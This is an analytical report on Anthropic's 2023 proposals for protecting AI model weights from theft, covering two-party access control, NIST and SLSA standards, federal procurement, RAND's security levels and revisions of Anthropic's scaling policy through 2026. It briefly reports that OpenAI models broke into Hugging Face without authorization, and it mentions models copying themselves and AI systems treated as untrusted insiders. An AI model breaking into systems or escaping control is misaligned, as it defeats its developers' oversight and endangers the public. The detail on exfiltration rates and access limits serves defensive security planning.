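A thief can delete the record and the weights will run just as well, because the model's calculations don't use the signature. The missing record might put off a customer who insisted on seeing one, but it wouldn't deter a thief who wants the model for private use.

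If investigators obtained a stolen model file, they could compare its hash with the developer's records, and an exact copy would match. But changing a single weight defeats the comparison, and a thief will probably change many, since removing the model's refusals involves fine-tuning it. Investigators would then need other evidence, such as a close similarity between the two sets of weights. If the thief runs the model on private machines, they would have no file to examine. Anthropic's phrase "chain of custody" is accurate for copies held by honest people, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that a stolen model will remain traceable.

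Under SLSA, reviewed code and signed builds make it harder for a lone engineer to steal weights by altering a program, though the framework isn't meant to keep files secret. The SSDF deals with theft more directly, and NIST's extension of it covers the theft of weights specifically.

### What NIST and industry groups did next

Anthropic had asked for the SSDF to be extended to AI models. NIST published the final version of its extension on 26 July 2024, a year and a day after Anthropic's post. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required NIST to write it, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic's request had any influence.

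Much of the extension applies practices that developers already follow for code to models, but it also adds new tasks, such as protecting weights from unauthorized access and modification. Booth and colleagues rate this task as a high priority. They recommend allowing only indirect access to weights, and suggest that developers consider barring human access altogether. A command that repairs Alice's damaged file without showing her its contents would fit this advice. They also list further protections that a developer might use, including encryption, digital signatures, multi-party authorization and "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Multi-party authorization was Anthropic's first proposal, so the standard that Anthropic had asked NIST to extend came to include it as an option.

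Under a new practice, developers should check training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, trace where it came from, and note which parts have no known origin. Booth and colleagues concede that tracing is sometimes impossible. They also recommend signing models and any later changes to them, scanning models for hidden flaws, and testing them again after retraining. They suggest storing models in safer file formats, since some common formats can carry code that runs when a person opens the file. They assign medium priority to tracking a model's provenance and giving its buyers signatures to check, and a higher priority to protecting the weights.

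The SSDF extension did what Anthropic asked for on model development, but like the SSDF itself, it doesn't cover deploying or operating AI systems. Companies outside government can choose whether to use it and which parts to follow. It mostly describes what to do, not how, although NIST was considering adding examples.

When NIST updated its SSDF page on 13 April 2026, it still listed the AI extension as final and knew of no similar extension by an outside group. The main framework had changed little. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) proposed new practices for continuous improvement and reliable software updates, neither specific to AI. NIST planned to finish version 1.2 by the end of March 2026, but its April page still listed version 1.1, from February 2022, as final.

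SLSA belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that has a project on AI and machine learning security. OpenSSF (2026) announced in November that it was expanding its AI security resources. Developers can already use SLSA's format to sign a record for a set of weights, but version 1.2 has no track for training or data, and a model's record can omit some of its training data. One idea for a future version, a stricter Build Level 4, might close that gap by requiring a complete list of inputs.

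Companies do not necessarily follow published standards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, concluded that the AI field had yet to adopt "systematic, sustainable practices" for security. This is a broad judgment rather than a count of companies using the SSDF or SLSA, and it was written partly by people who work for firms that sell AI security services.

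## What Anthropic asked of government, and what followed

Anthropic wanted government to influence AI companies' security in two ways, as a customer and as a partner. By December 2026, the White House had withdrawn the purchasing rules that Anthropic had modeled its proposal on. Parts of the partnership existed, but nearly all were voluntary.

### Federal purchasing as a lever

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, a few months after the SolarWinds attack was discovered. The order led the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend money, to set rules for buying software. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), an article by lawyers at Covington, describes what OMB did next.

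In September 2022, OMB told agencies to have each software supplier sign an attestation, in which the supplier itself vouched that it followed NIST's guidance on secure development. The rule covered operating systems, applications and cloud-based services, so it probably also covered an AI model that an agency used over the internet. OMB later clarified that the maker of the finished product had to sign. If the maker couldn't sign, an agency that wanted to keep using the product had to ask OMB for more time. In March 2024, OMB and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published a common form for all agencies.

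Anthropic's post came eight months before that form, when the policy it presented as a success had barely begun to operate. Software companies may well have spent money in anticipation, but Anthropic gave no figures.

Anthropic expected purchasing rules for cloud providers to have "an effect similar to broad market regulation" and to reach even AI companies with no federal customers. If a provider must require two approvals before its own staff can access a server, it may find it cheaper to do this in every data center than to maintain two sets of procedures. Every AI company that rents from the provider would then benefit.

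But a provider may decide that separate procedures are worth the expense. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for government customers, and could apply the stricter controls only there. Also, a provider controls only its own staff and machines. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob work for the AI company, which decides whether Alice needs Bob's approval to open the weights. A rule for cloud providers would change this only if the providers had to impose it on their customers.

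A rule for cloud providers can achieve less as developers own more computers, and Anthropic has also begun building its own data centers. In October 2026, it gave this construction as a reason for adding physical security goals to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety and security goals with dates.

### The end of the attestation rules

In 2025, the Trump administration revoked one of two Biden-era orders on cybersecurity. According to Inside Government Contracts, this ended plans to develop the attestation system further but left the existing requirement in force. OMB's director rescinded that requirement on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Each agency now sets its own policy according to its risks. It may still ask for the attestation form and may add other contract requirements, such as a list of a product's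 components.

Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Anthropic, by contrast, had claimed that the rules made companies invest in security. Neither offered evidence, so it remains unclear whether the attestations made software safer. SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* criticized the change and said it was odd that OMB still endorsed the resources created under the policy it had rescinded.

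The loss of a uniform rule matters more to Anthropic's plan than the loss of the form. A supplier has good reason to change how it works everywhere if every agency demands the same thing, but if only one does, it may just make a special arrangement for that contract.

No federal purchasing rule appears to have required AI developers to use two-party control. The attestations covered secure software development in general. NIST's 2024 extension of the SSDF to AI listed multi-party authorization, but only as an option. An agency could still write the requirement into its own contracts.

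OpenAI has since revived the idea of using the government's buying power by including a "procurement gate" in its blueprint for federal AI rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that both the gate and the blueprint's outside audits depend on earlier steps that OpenAI did not spell out. For instance, an agency can hardly turn away developers that fail an audit until someone has decided what counts as passing.

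The federal government came closer to a binding rule on model weights with President Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights, both physically and against hackers, but did not require them to meet any particular standard. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

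### What critical infrastructure status would have added

The United States recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, financial services and information technology. Each has a lead federal agency, such as the Treasury for financial services and the Department of Homeland Security for information technology. Companies in a sector typically form a council, which works with a matching council of officials on security plans and exercises. The lead agency needs powers from other laws to fine companies or tell them how to run their security, because designation alone doesn't grant them.

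The sub-sector that Anthropic suggested has a precedent. In January 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 election, the Department of Homeland Security made election systems a sub-sector of the existing government facilities sector. State and local officials kept control of elections and gained priority for federal security help and, the following year, their own information-sharing center.

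Financial firms share warnings through a similar center, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which dates from 1999. Suppose a bank finds that criminals are emailing its staff a malicious file. The bank sends the center the file's hash and the address of the criminals' server. The center can remove the bank's name and add a label limiting who else may see the warning before passing it to other members. Those members can block the server, perhaps before the criminals target them. Officials can add warnings from their own intelligence. Congress encouraged these exchanges with a 2015 law that protected companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims over them.

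AI companies could use the same method against thieves. A company that caught a spy applying for a job, or an intruder using a plausible story to win approval, could warn the others within hours. The information technology sector already had an information-sharing center, so they didn't need a new sub-sector for this. But a sub-sector would have given them a group limited to companies that face the same attackers, officials assigned to their problem, and probably an easier route to classified warnings. It would not have required anyone to adopt two-party control.

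Anthropic's comparison with banks also omits much of the government's oversight of them. Federal examiners inspect banks' security, and since 2022 banks have had to notify their regulators of serious computer incidents within 36 hours. Banks cooperate voluntarily in addition to meeting these requirements. Anthropic proposed that AI companies start with voluntary cooperation and left most requirements for later.

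### What existed by December 2026

There is no sign that the government created an AI sub-sector. Companies, the White House and California have set up or proposed other arrangements that serve some of the same purposes.

| Arrangement | Is it binding? | Does it cover the security of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | No, companies choose what to share | Yes, through warnings about attempted break-ins |
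| Federal AI information-sharing center, proposed July 2025 | No | Possibly, though mainly meant for other industries |
| Federal clearinghouse for software flaws, June 2026 | No | Only indirectly |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Yes | Yes, but companies choose their own protections |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Not explicitly |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the day after Anthropic's post. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members, those four plus Amazon and Meta. All the members have signed its information-sharing agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They can use it to warn each other about attempts to access their models without permission, flaws in safeguards and dangerous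 new abilities.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged details of security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. These exchanges show that the channel works, but jailbreaks concern the misuse of models more than the theft of weights. The agreement also covers only companies, while Anthropic had asked for a channel that included government.

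After Anthropic and other developers had sent in suggestions, the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for an AI information-sharing center under the Department of Homeland Security. The center's main job would be to warn operators of critical infrastructure about AI-related threats, so AI companies would supply information more than they would receive protection. It is unclear whether the center had opened by late 2026.

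Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, did not mention that center. It instead gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators can help find and fix software flaws. The clearinghouse could close some of the holes an attacker might use to reach model weights, but that isn't its purpose. Developers can also choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Officials who handle these models must protect them, including against insiders. Trump specified that the order did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

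California's SB 53 is the only binding arrangement in the table. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the framework must cover how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfer "by internal or external parties," which includes disloyal employees. Weights are "unreleased" if the company hasn't published them, so the term covers the weights of a model like Claude, which customers use only over the internet. The company picks its own protections, so it could comply without two-party control if it described another approach and followed it.

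SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. But the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) counts the theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a model and used it for a year without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground.

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. SpaceX took xAI's place in the later talks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor what their models can do and how they behave, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether it works, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

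The companies set their first deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

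These controls are meant to catch a model that breaks into other systems, or that could help someone make a weapon. An auditor could interpret them broadly enough to check who can access the weights, but the accord's four layers, as Mascellino describes them, don't require that. Amazon and Microsoft, whose cloud businesses were central to Anthropic's purchasing idea, did not sign.

### What Anthropic asked for in June 2026

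In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) asked for legal duties, enforced by a government agency, instead of the voluntary first phase it had proposed earlier. The duties would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Such a company would have to run a security program covering weights, training systems, the systems that serve customers, and internal development. The program would have to protect against both outsiders and insiders, with stronger protection where a breach would do more harm. The company would describe the program to the public in general terms and give the agency details on request. It would also hire or assign people to attack its defenses, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and how far it had fixed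 them. These tests would cover research secrets as well as weights, whereas Anthropic's 2023 measures offered little protection for research. Outside evaluators with sensitive access would need strong security of their own.

Anthropic also wanted companies to report the theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it. Its definition of a critical safety incident follows California's in most respects but drops the condition that someone be hurt. This is an improvement for weight security, since a theft matters as soon as someone copies the file. Reports would go to relevant federal agencies and national laboratories, and would be exempt from public records laws. But 15 days is much longer than the 36 hours banks have, and thieves who succeed at one company could try the same method at another well before the report is due.

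The framework does not mention two-party control, which Anthropic had called "necessary" in 2023, or the SSDF, SLSA, purchasing rules or an AI sub-sector. Instead, it describes the result a security program should achieve and leaves the methods to each company. That makes the proposal easier to keep current but harder to enforce, because an inspector can more easily check whether one person can open the weights alone than whether a program is "robust to external and insider threats."

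Enforcement is the weakest part of the security proposals. Anthropic listed fines for failing to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but none specifically for poor security. Poor security in itself was also not among its suggested grounds for an agency to block new models. The agency might still act if a risk assessment found that a deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, perhaps partly because someone could steal it. Companies would also have to certify each year that they had followed their own framework, with penalties for serious misstatements, so an agency could more easily punish a company for lying about its security than for having poor security.

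Anthropic kept the idea of sharing threat information from 2023 and made it more specific. It asked for legal protection for AI companies that share threat intelligence with each other and with government, and for antitrust exemptions when they share information about biological threats. It also wanted channels for reporting distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Two-party control offers no protection against these attacks, because the attacker copies some of the model's abilities without touching its weights.

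Anthropic's later requests go further on other risks. In November, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei had suggested a law that would let a federal center decide when companies should pause training. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic also promised a proposal on outside evaluators by 15 December and, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation for not publishing one.

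### Voluntary partnership or binding rules

Supporters of voluntary partnership can point to its speed. Six companies set deadlines for hiring auditors about two months after signing the accord, while Congress remained at an impasse over AI legislation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start." Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models and praised the companies' "self-policing." Vought's complaint about attestations is also fair, because a company can sign a form each year without improving its security. And companies may share less about their failures if a regulator can use the information against them.

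Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of companies' unsafe decisions. His argument applies strongly to model weights. If a thief used a stolen model to build a weapon, most of the victims would have no connection to the company that lost it, so the company has too little reason to pay for the protection the public would want. Competition adds to the problem. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that its executives had pushed for faster testing. The break-in was carried out by models acting without authorization, not by thieves, but the same pressure to move quickly would affect both kinds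 of security.

Private arrangements are also hard for outsiders to judge. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration would not publish its voluntary framework for evaluating models. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsored a bill to regulate frontier AI, wanted oversight to sit in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned." Some secrecy about a company's defenses makes sense, since a full description would help thieves, but there is less reason to keep secret the standards by which government judges the company.

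Binding rules can be weak too. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, which required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. The group also wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards. An agency with that power could require two-party control for stored weights now and replace the rule if something better came along.

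Voluntary sharing suits warnings about failed attacks, because a company risks little by admitting them. The case for a legal duty to report is strongest for successful thefts, because a company whose weights are stolen may fear for its customers, share price and reputation, and outsiders may never learn of the theft.

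## How the proposals were received and who else adopted them

Anthropic's July 2023 post drew little public response. Mainstream news outlets appear to have largely ignored it, and the few people who commented mostly approved. Other organizations later described similar controls in more detail, but there is little evidence that they got the idea from Anthropic.

### Reactions in 2023

The trade publication Maginative ran a short, favorable summary, *Anthropic Calls for Stringent Security Safeguards for Frontier AI Models*. In it, McKay wrote that the company was "leading by example" and uncritically repeated its claim that small labs could afford the controls. McKay also wrote that governments and labs must consider treating the sector as "critical infrastructure," omitting Anthropic's qualifier "something akin to."

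Anthropic's post also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One reader was happy that the company was taking security seriously but "a little sad about the paucity of details" on cooperation with government, the subject the reader had thought about most. The complaint was fair, since Anthropic had not said what information companies and agencies would share with each other, or how.

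Another commenter praised the post and listed measures it had left out. Some came from a 2023 paper by Schuett and colleagues on best practices for AI companies: rigorous background checks on directors, senior executives and key employees, a plan for responding to break-ins, and isolation of sufficiently dangerous models. The commenter added audits, penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break in), a program against insider threats and perhaps a policy on disclosing breaches. Background checks would make it less likely that Alice or Bob is a spy, and penetration tests would show whether an intruder could get around Bob's approval. But a few comments on a sympathetic forum are weak evidence of what security professionals thought.

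People disagreed more about whether companies should keep weights secret at all. In a Stanford policy brief quoted by VentureBeat, Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and others argued that openly available weights counter market concentration and help innovation. They found only limited evidence that open weights add risk beyond what closed models and older technologies already pose. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, said that security usually comes from openness because anyone can look for flaws. That argument is stronger for software than for weights, which nobody can check by reading. Heather Frase of Georgetown University pointed out that people harmed by open models, such as victims of deepfake scams, often never chose to download them.

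These arguments concern whether to publish a model. A company that keeps its model private, for safety or to protect its intellectual property, still has to choose how to guard the weights. The critics VentureBeat quoted did not object to two-party control.

### The exchange with the UK government

Before hosting an AI safety summit in November 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) covered nine areas, and the company also sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October. The answer on security, *Security controls including securing model weights*, is only a few sentences long. In it, Anthropic repeats some of the July post's language and says the post describes the company's views and practices "in detail." Anthropic had not said in the post which controls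 were already working, so the answer gave the UK government no new information about the company's progress.

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI replied that it shared the weights of unreleased models only with Microsoft, its technology partner, and that other outsiders could use its most capable models only over the internet.

The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) set out practices that readers could compare with the companies' policies. Its security chapter recommends screening permanent, temporary and contract workers according to their roles, making the board responsible for security, and keeping track of models and data so that a company can return to a safe version after an attack. None of the eight security practices requires a second person to approve access. The government called the document a "potential menu" and did not require any particular combination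 of measures. Six of the document's nine topics, including security, came from commitments that companies had made in July 2023, so those commitments probably shaped the chapter more than Anthropic's post did.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND organized its 2024 study of model weight security around five levels, defined by the attackers a system can probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Anthropic had not said in its 2023 proposals which attackers its measures should stop.

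| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Login with more than a password, logs of access to weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | The SSDF, penetration tests by outsiders, reporting of severe breaches |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | No persistent access, two approvals for changes to sensitive code, background checks |
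| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | SLSA Level 3 for all software, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

RAND said that these lists were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime," and that companies should adapt them. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

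Anthropic's recommendations are spread across three of these levels. A company that adopted all of them would still fall short of SL3, since it might have no background checks, outside tests or limits on copying. RAND also introduces two-party control at a level meant to stop criminals and insiders, not the most advanced attackers Anthropic had in mind.

RAND also applies the rule differently. Under Anthropic's proposal, any coworker could approve Alice's request. At SL3, RAND wants security staff to review sensitive actions before they happen, which may cause long delays. It requires two people to approve updates to sensitive code, and warns that nobody should be able to bypass this by forcing a change through or editing files directly. Making another full copy of the weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

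At SL4, guards and electronic systems must prevent any individual, or even a pair, from physically reaching the weights without further approval. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must also wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

### Limiting what an approved person can take

RAND's main addition to Anthropic's proposals is a defense against someone who has permission to use the weights. At SL3, even authorized employees can't read the weights file directly. They have to use software that makes copying difficult, work on an isolated network, or run their code in an environment that limits how much data can leave.

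In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher can take out one gigabyte of data a month. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. But RAND warns that a thief could store each weight less precisely, in four bits, and still have a model that works fairly well. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the compressed copy is a quarter of the size, and one researcher would need about 21 years to remove it. An attacker who controlled 50 such accounts, the number RAND suggests as a possible maximum, would need five months.

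RAND's suggested limits on how much data can leave are not quite consistent. It suggests keeping the yearly total below 1% of the size of the weights, or 10 gigabytes for a model with 1 terabyte of weights. But fifty researchers using their full allowances of 1 gigabyte a month would take out 600 gigabytes a year. Staying under the suggested total would limit each to about 17 megabytes a month, which would restrict research much more. The experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them very useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work.

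RAND also recommends gathering all copies of the weights into a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to the weights. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights under an output limit, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic.

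There was overwhelming agreement on confidential computing, in which a protected part of a processor decrypts the weights and runs only approved code. In mid-2024, RAND considered it a major improvement but not yet ready for production. RAND also judged that SL5 as a whole was impossible to achieve at that time.

In July 2026, RAND adapted the scale to research findings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain such findings and proposed five corresponding security levels.

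### Whether two-party control became common

At least two of Anthropic's largest competitors have endorsed some form of the control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Shah and colleagues want to limit how many people can "unilaterally access model weights," and propose building and then securing interfaces through which researchers can do their normal work. This is a goal, and the passage does not state how many people at Google DeepMind could still access the weights alone. Shah and colleagues also treat the AI system itself as a possible untrusted insider, whose access should be restricted in case it acts against its developer's wishes.

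OpenAI said in a June 2024 post about its research infrastructure that employees needed approval from more than one person to access storage holding sensitive model weights. This is close to what Anthropic proposed, although OpenAI's own statement is the only evidence of the practice.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more flexible. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code calls for them to restrict access to unreleased weights to the people and software that need it, limit how many people can bypass the secure interfaces, and run background checks on people with access. But a company can substitute other measures that achieve the same aims, so a signatory doesn't necessarily use two-party control. The security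 commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, which is consistent with Falcon's argument that guarding such a model achieves little.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, estimates that frontier AI companies are at roughly SL3 security. If that is right, two-party approval of sensitive code should be standard among them. The estimate is industry-wide, though, and the article also mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. Groups such as the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI grade individual companies, but they rely mostly on what the companies publish or tell them. A company can therefore improve its grade by clearly promising two-party control, without the graders testing whether one employee can get around it.

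Even if most leading developers now use the control, Anthropic may deserve little of the credit. Google engineers described multi-party authorization in a 2020 book on secure systems, and RAND recommends another chapter of that book for its advice on insiders. Anthropic may itself have borrowed the idea from Google, where Clinton worked for 11 years before joining Anthropic in 2023, a few months before the post. OpenAI's 2023 statement to the UK about "insider threat safeguards" closely follows the wording of the White House commitments, which predate Anthropic's post.

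Anthropic may have had some influence on RAND, which thanked Clinton for contributing to its study. But RAND also consulted security staff from several AI companies and specialists from government, many of whom would have known the two-person rule already. Anthropic was early in publicly urging AI companies to adopt the rule, but there is no good evidence that any of them adopted it because of Anthropic's post.

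### Vagueness, cost and outside checks

RAND's study is the best answer to the complaint that Anthropic's proposals were vague, because it matches security measures to particular attackers and suggests how many people should have access. RAND observed in 2024 that AI companies' voluntary safety policies had not yet set out concrete plans for security. It also said that overly exact proposals could lead a company to focus on completing a fixed list and neglect its own weak points. Anthropic became somewhat more specific in May 2025, when its report on new safeguards named two-party authorization, limits on outgoing data, and controls on the software that employees' computers can run.

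The objection that security slows researchers down is harder to dismiss. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that there were "creative ways" to limit the effect of security on productivity, but did not describe any. Clinton told VentureBeat that researchers should feel the security team was helping them succeed. RAND and Google DeepMind offer a more practical answer, which is to let researchers work through secure interfaces. A researcher who can fine-tune a model through one doesn't need the weights file. Yet RAND concedes that many existing tools, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work inside, need full access to the weights. Someone would have to rebuild those tools, or researchers would have to use them on an isolated network.

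Small companies would also have trouble finding the security staff. Ladish (2024) recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that Anthropic's entire security team in 2022 was Ladish and Ben Mann, both part-time. RAND expects a company at SL3 to have a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of its employees if that is more. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in late 2023, so two dozen would have been about 8% of its staff.

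Anthropic addressed the lack of outside checks gradually. In its 2025 response to a draft report from California's working group on AI, it welcomed the group's emphasis on companies disclosing how they protect models from theft. Disclosure lets outsiders compare companies' promises, but it doesn't show that the controls work. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic went further by asking for mandatory tests of a company's defenses, although the company's own employees could carry them out.

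RAND is stricter even at SL2, where an accredited outside organization must try to break in before the company considers its system secure. At SL3, the testers also get employee credentials and the system's design and code, so they can try what a disloyal engineer would, including getting to the weights without a second person's approval.

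## How the Responsible Scaling Policy took up the proposals, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic could commit itself to its July 2023 proposals by writing them into its RSP, without a law or a purchasing rule. It issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The first listed multi-party controls, the SSDF and SLSA among the protections that more dangerous models would need. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which appears to be the newest, names none of them.

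| Document | Two-party control | SSDF and SLSA | Cooperation with government and other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, September 2023 | Required for future ASL-3 models | Required for future ASL-3 models, as examples of suitable standards | Required in part |
| Versions 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | Replaced by a general standard | Replaced by a general standard | Anthropic shares its findings with policymakers |
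| Separate plan, October 2024 | Planned for access to weights | SLSA planned, as an example; SSDF absent | Planned sharing of threat intelligence with partners |
| Version 3.4, July 2026 | Not named, but among the existing protections that Anthropic promises to match | Not named | Recommended, as outside oversight of all frontier developers |

### Version 1.0: a list for models that did not yet exist

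Anthropic modeled the first RSP loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, paired a description of a model's capabilities with a set of protections. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, such as Claude 2, which Anthropic did not think would pose a significant risk of catastrophe even if stolen. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

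Anthropic promised to have its ASL-3 security in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and to pause training if the security wasn't ready. If a model turned out to have passed the ASL-3 threshold already, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its chief executive and head of security would consider deleting them. A missing security control was therefore supposed to delay the next model, which gave the whole company a reason to get the control built.

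At ASL-2, Anthropic committed to limiting access to weights to people whose jobs required it, and to running a program to detect insider threats. It did not commit to having a second person approve each request. In July it had called that rule necessary and said it was already adopting it, but eight weeks later it promised it only for models at the next level. Anthropic could still have adopted the rule sooner, but outsiders could not yet hold it to that.

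The wording at ASL-3 was also loose. Anthropic wrote that "specifications like SSDF and SLSA" must provide tamper-proof infrastructure, including a secure build pipeline and cryptographic signature checks when software is deployed. The word "like" allowed other standards, and Anthropic named no SLSA level. On two-party control, Anthropic wrote only that insider threat programs should "require multi-party controls." It did not specify which actions needed a second person, whether access would expire, or whether the rule covered research systems. A company could arguably have complied by requiring two approvals for one rare operation, such as making a new full copy of the weights. The July post had been clearer, since it at least ruled out persistent access.

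In other ways, version 1.0 went further than the July post. Employees were to use the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. That would make it harder for Alice, the engineer in the earlier example, to copy the file once Bob had approved her request. Anthropic also said it would share training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings for a training run, only with people who needed to know them. By September 2023, Anthropic had begun to classify its confidential data, but dividing up access to its code was still a goal.

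Version 1.0 contained only parts of the July proposal on cooperation. At ASL-3, Anthropic would exchange information with other AI companies about flaws, incidents and national security threats, and would work with law enforcement or national security authorities in the most serious cases of misuse. It also planned to use its contracts to require companies that distributed its models to accept the same or similar safety measures, such as security. It had wanted governments to use their purchasing in a somewhat similar way.

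Anthropic committed to its ASL-3 security measures as "themes", which it described as a preview of a fuller list it would publish after RAND's study of weight security came out. For ASL-4, it only guessed that stealing a model would need to be too expensive even for a state with help from many employees, and that outside auditors would need to confirm that the protections were real.

### Version 2.0: a standard in place of the list

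RAND published its study in May 2024. In October, Anthropic removed the list of ASL-3 controls from the RSP instead of expanding it. Under version 2.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company would assess whether a model that needed ASL-3 security was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal its weights. (Anthropic's later Frontier Safety Roadmap describes the aim as protection against "most attackers.") Anthropic still had to show that it met the policy's requirements, but its summary of the change described them as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused." The company wanted to be able to adapt its protections as it learned more about the risks.

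In version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic added steps for judging its own safeguards. Staff would collect the evidence on them in a report, colleagues would criticize it, and outside experts would comment. Anthropic would then decide whether it had met the standard. The policy still required the ASL-3 safeguards before Anthropic could deploy or store a model that had passed a danger threshold, but if it couldn't put them in place immediately, it could reduce the risk by other means until it did.

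The list in version 1.0 committed Anthropic to the SSDF, SLSA and multi-party controls for ASL-3 models, but it never applied to one. All the company's models were still at ASL-2 when it removed the list, and it first activated ASL-3 safeguards seven months later, in May 2025. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it was already starting to build the controls, so removing the list doesn't mean that it abandoned them.

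In version 2.0, Anthropic also dropped an ASL-2 measure, its version 1.0 promise to watch for distillation attacks. It reasoned that models kept under ASL-2 protections could not yet do enough harm to justify the monitoring.

### A plan that names the controls but does not bind

On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic published what it called "non-binding" descriptions of its future ASL-3 safeguards on the web page where it reports changes to the RSP. The security plan has 17 headings, from buying laptops to sweeping for hidden listening devices.

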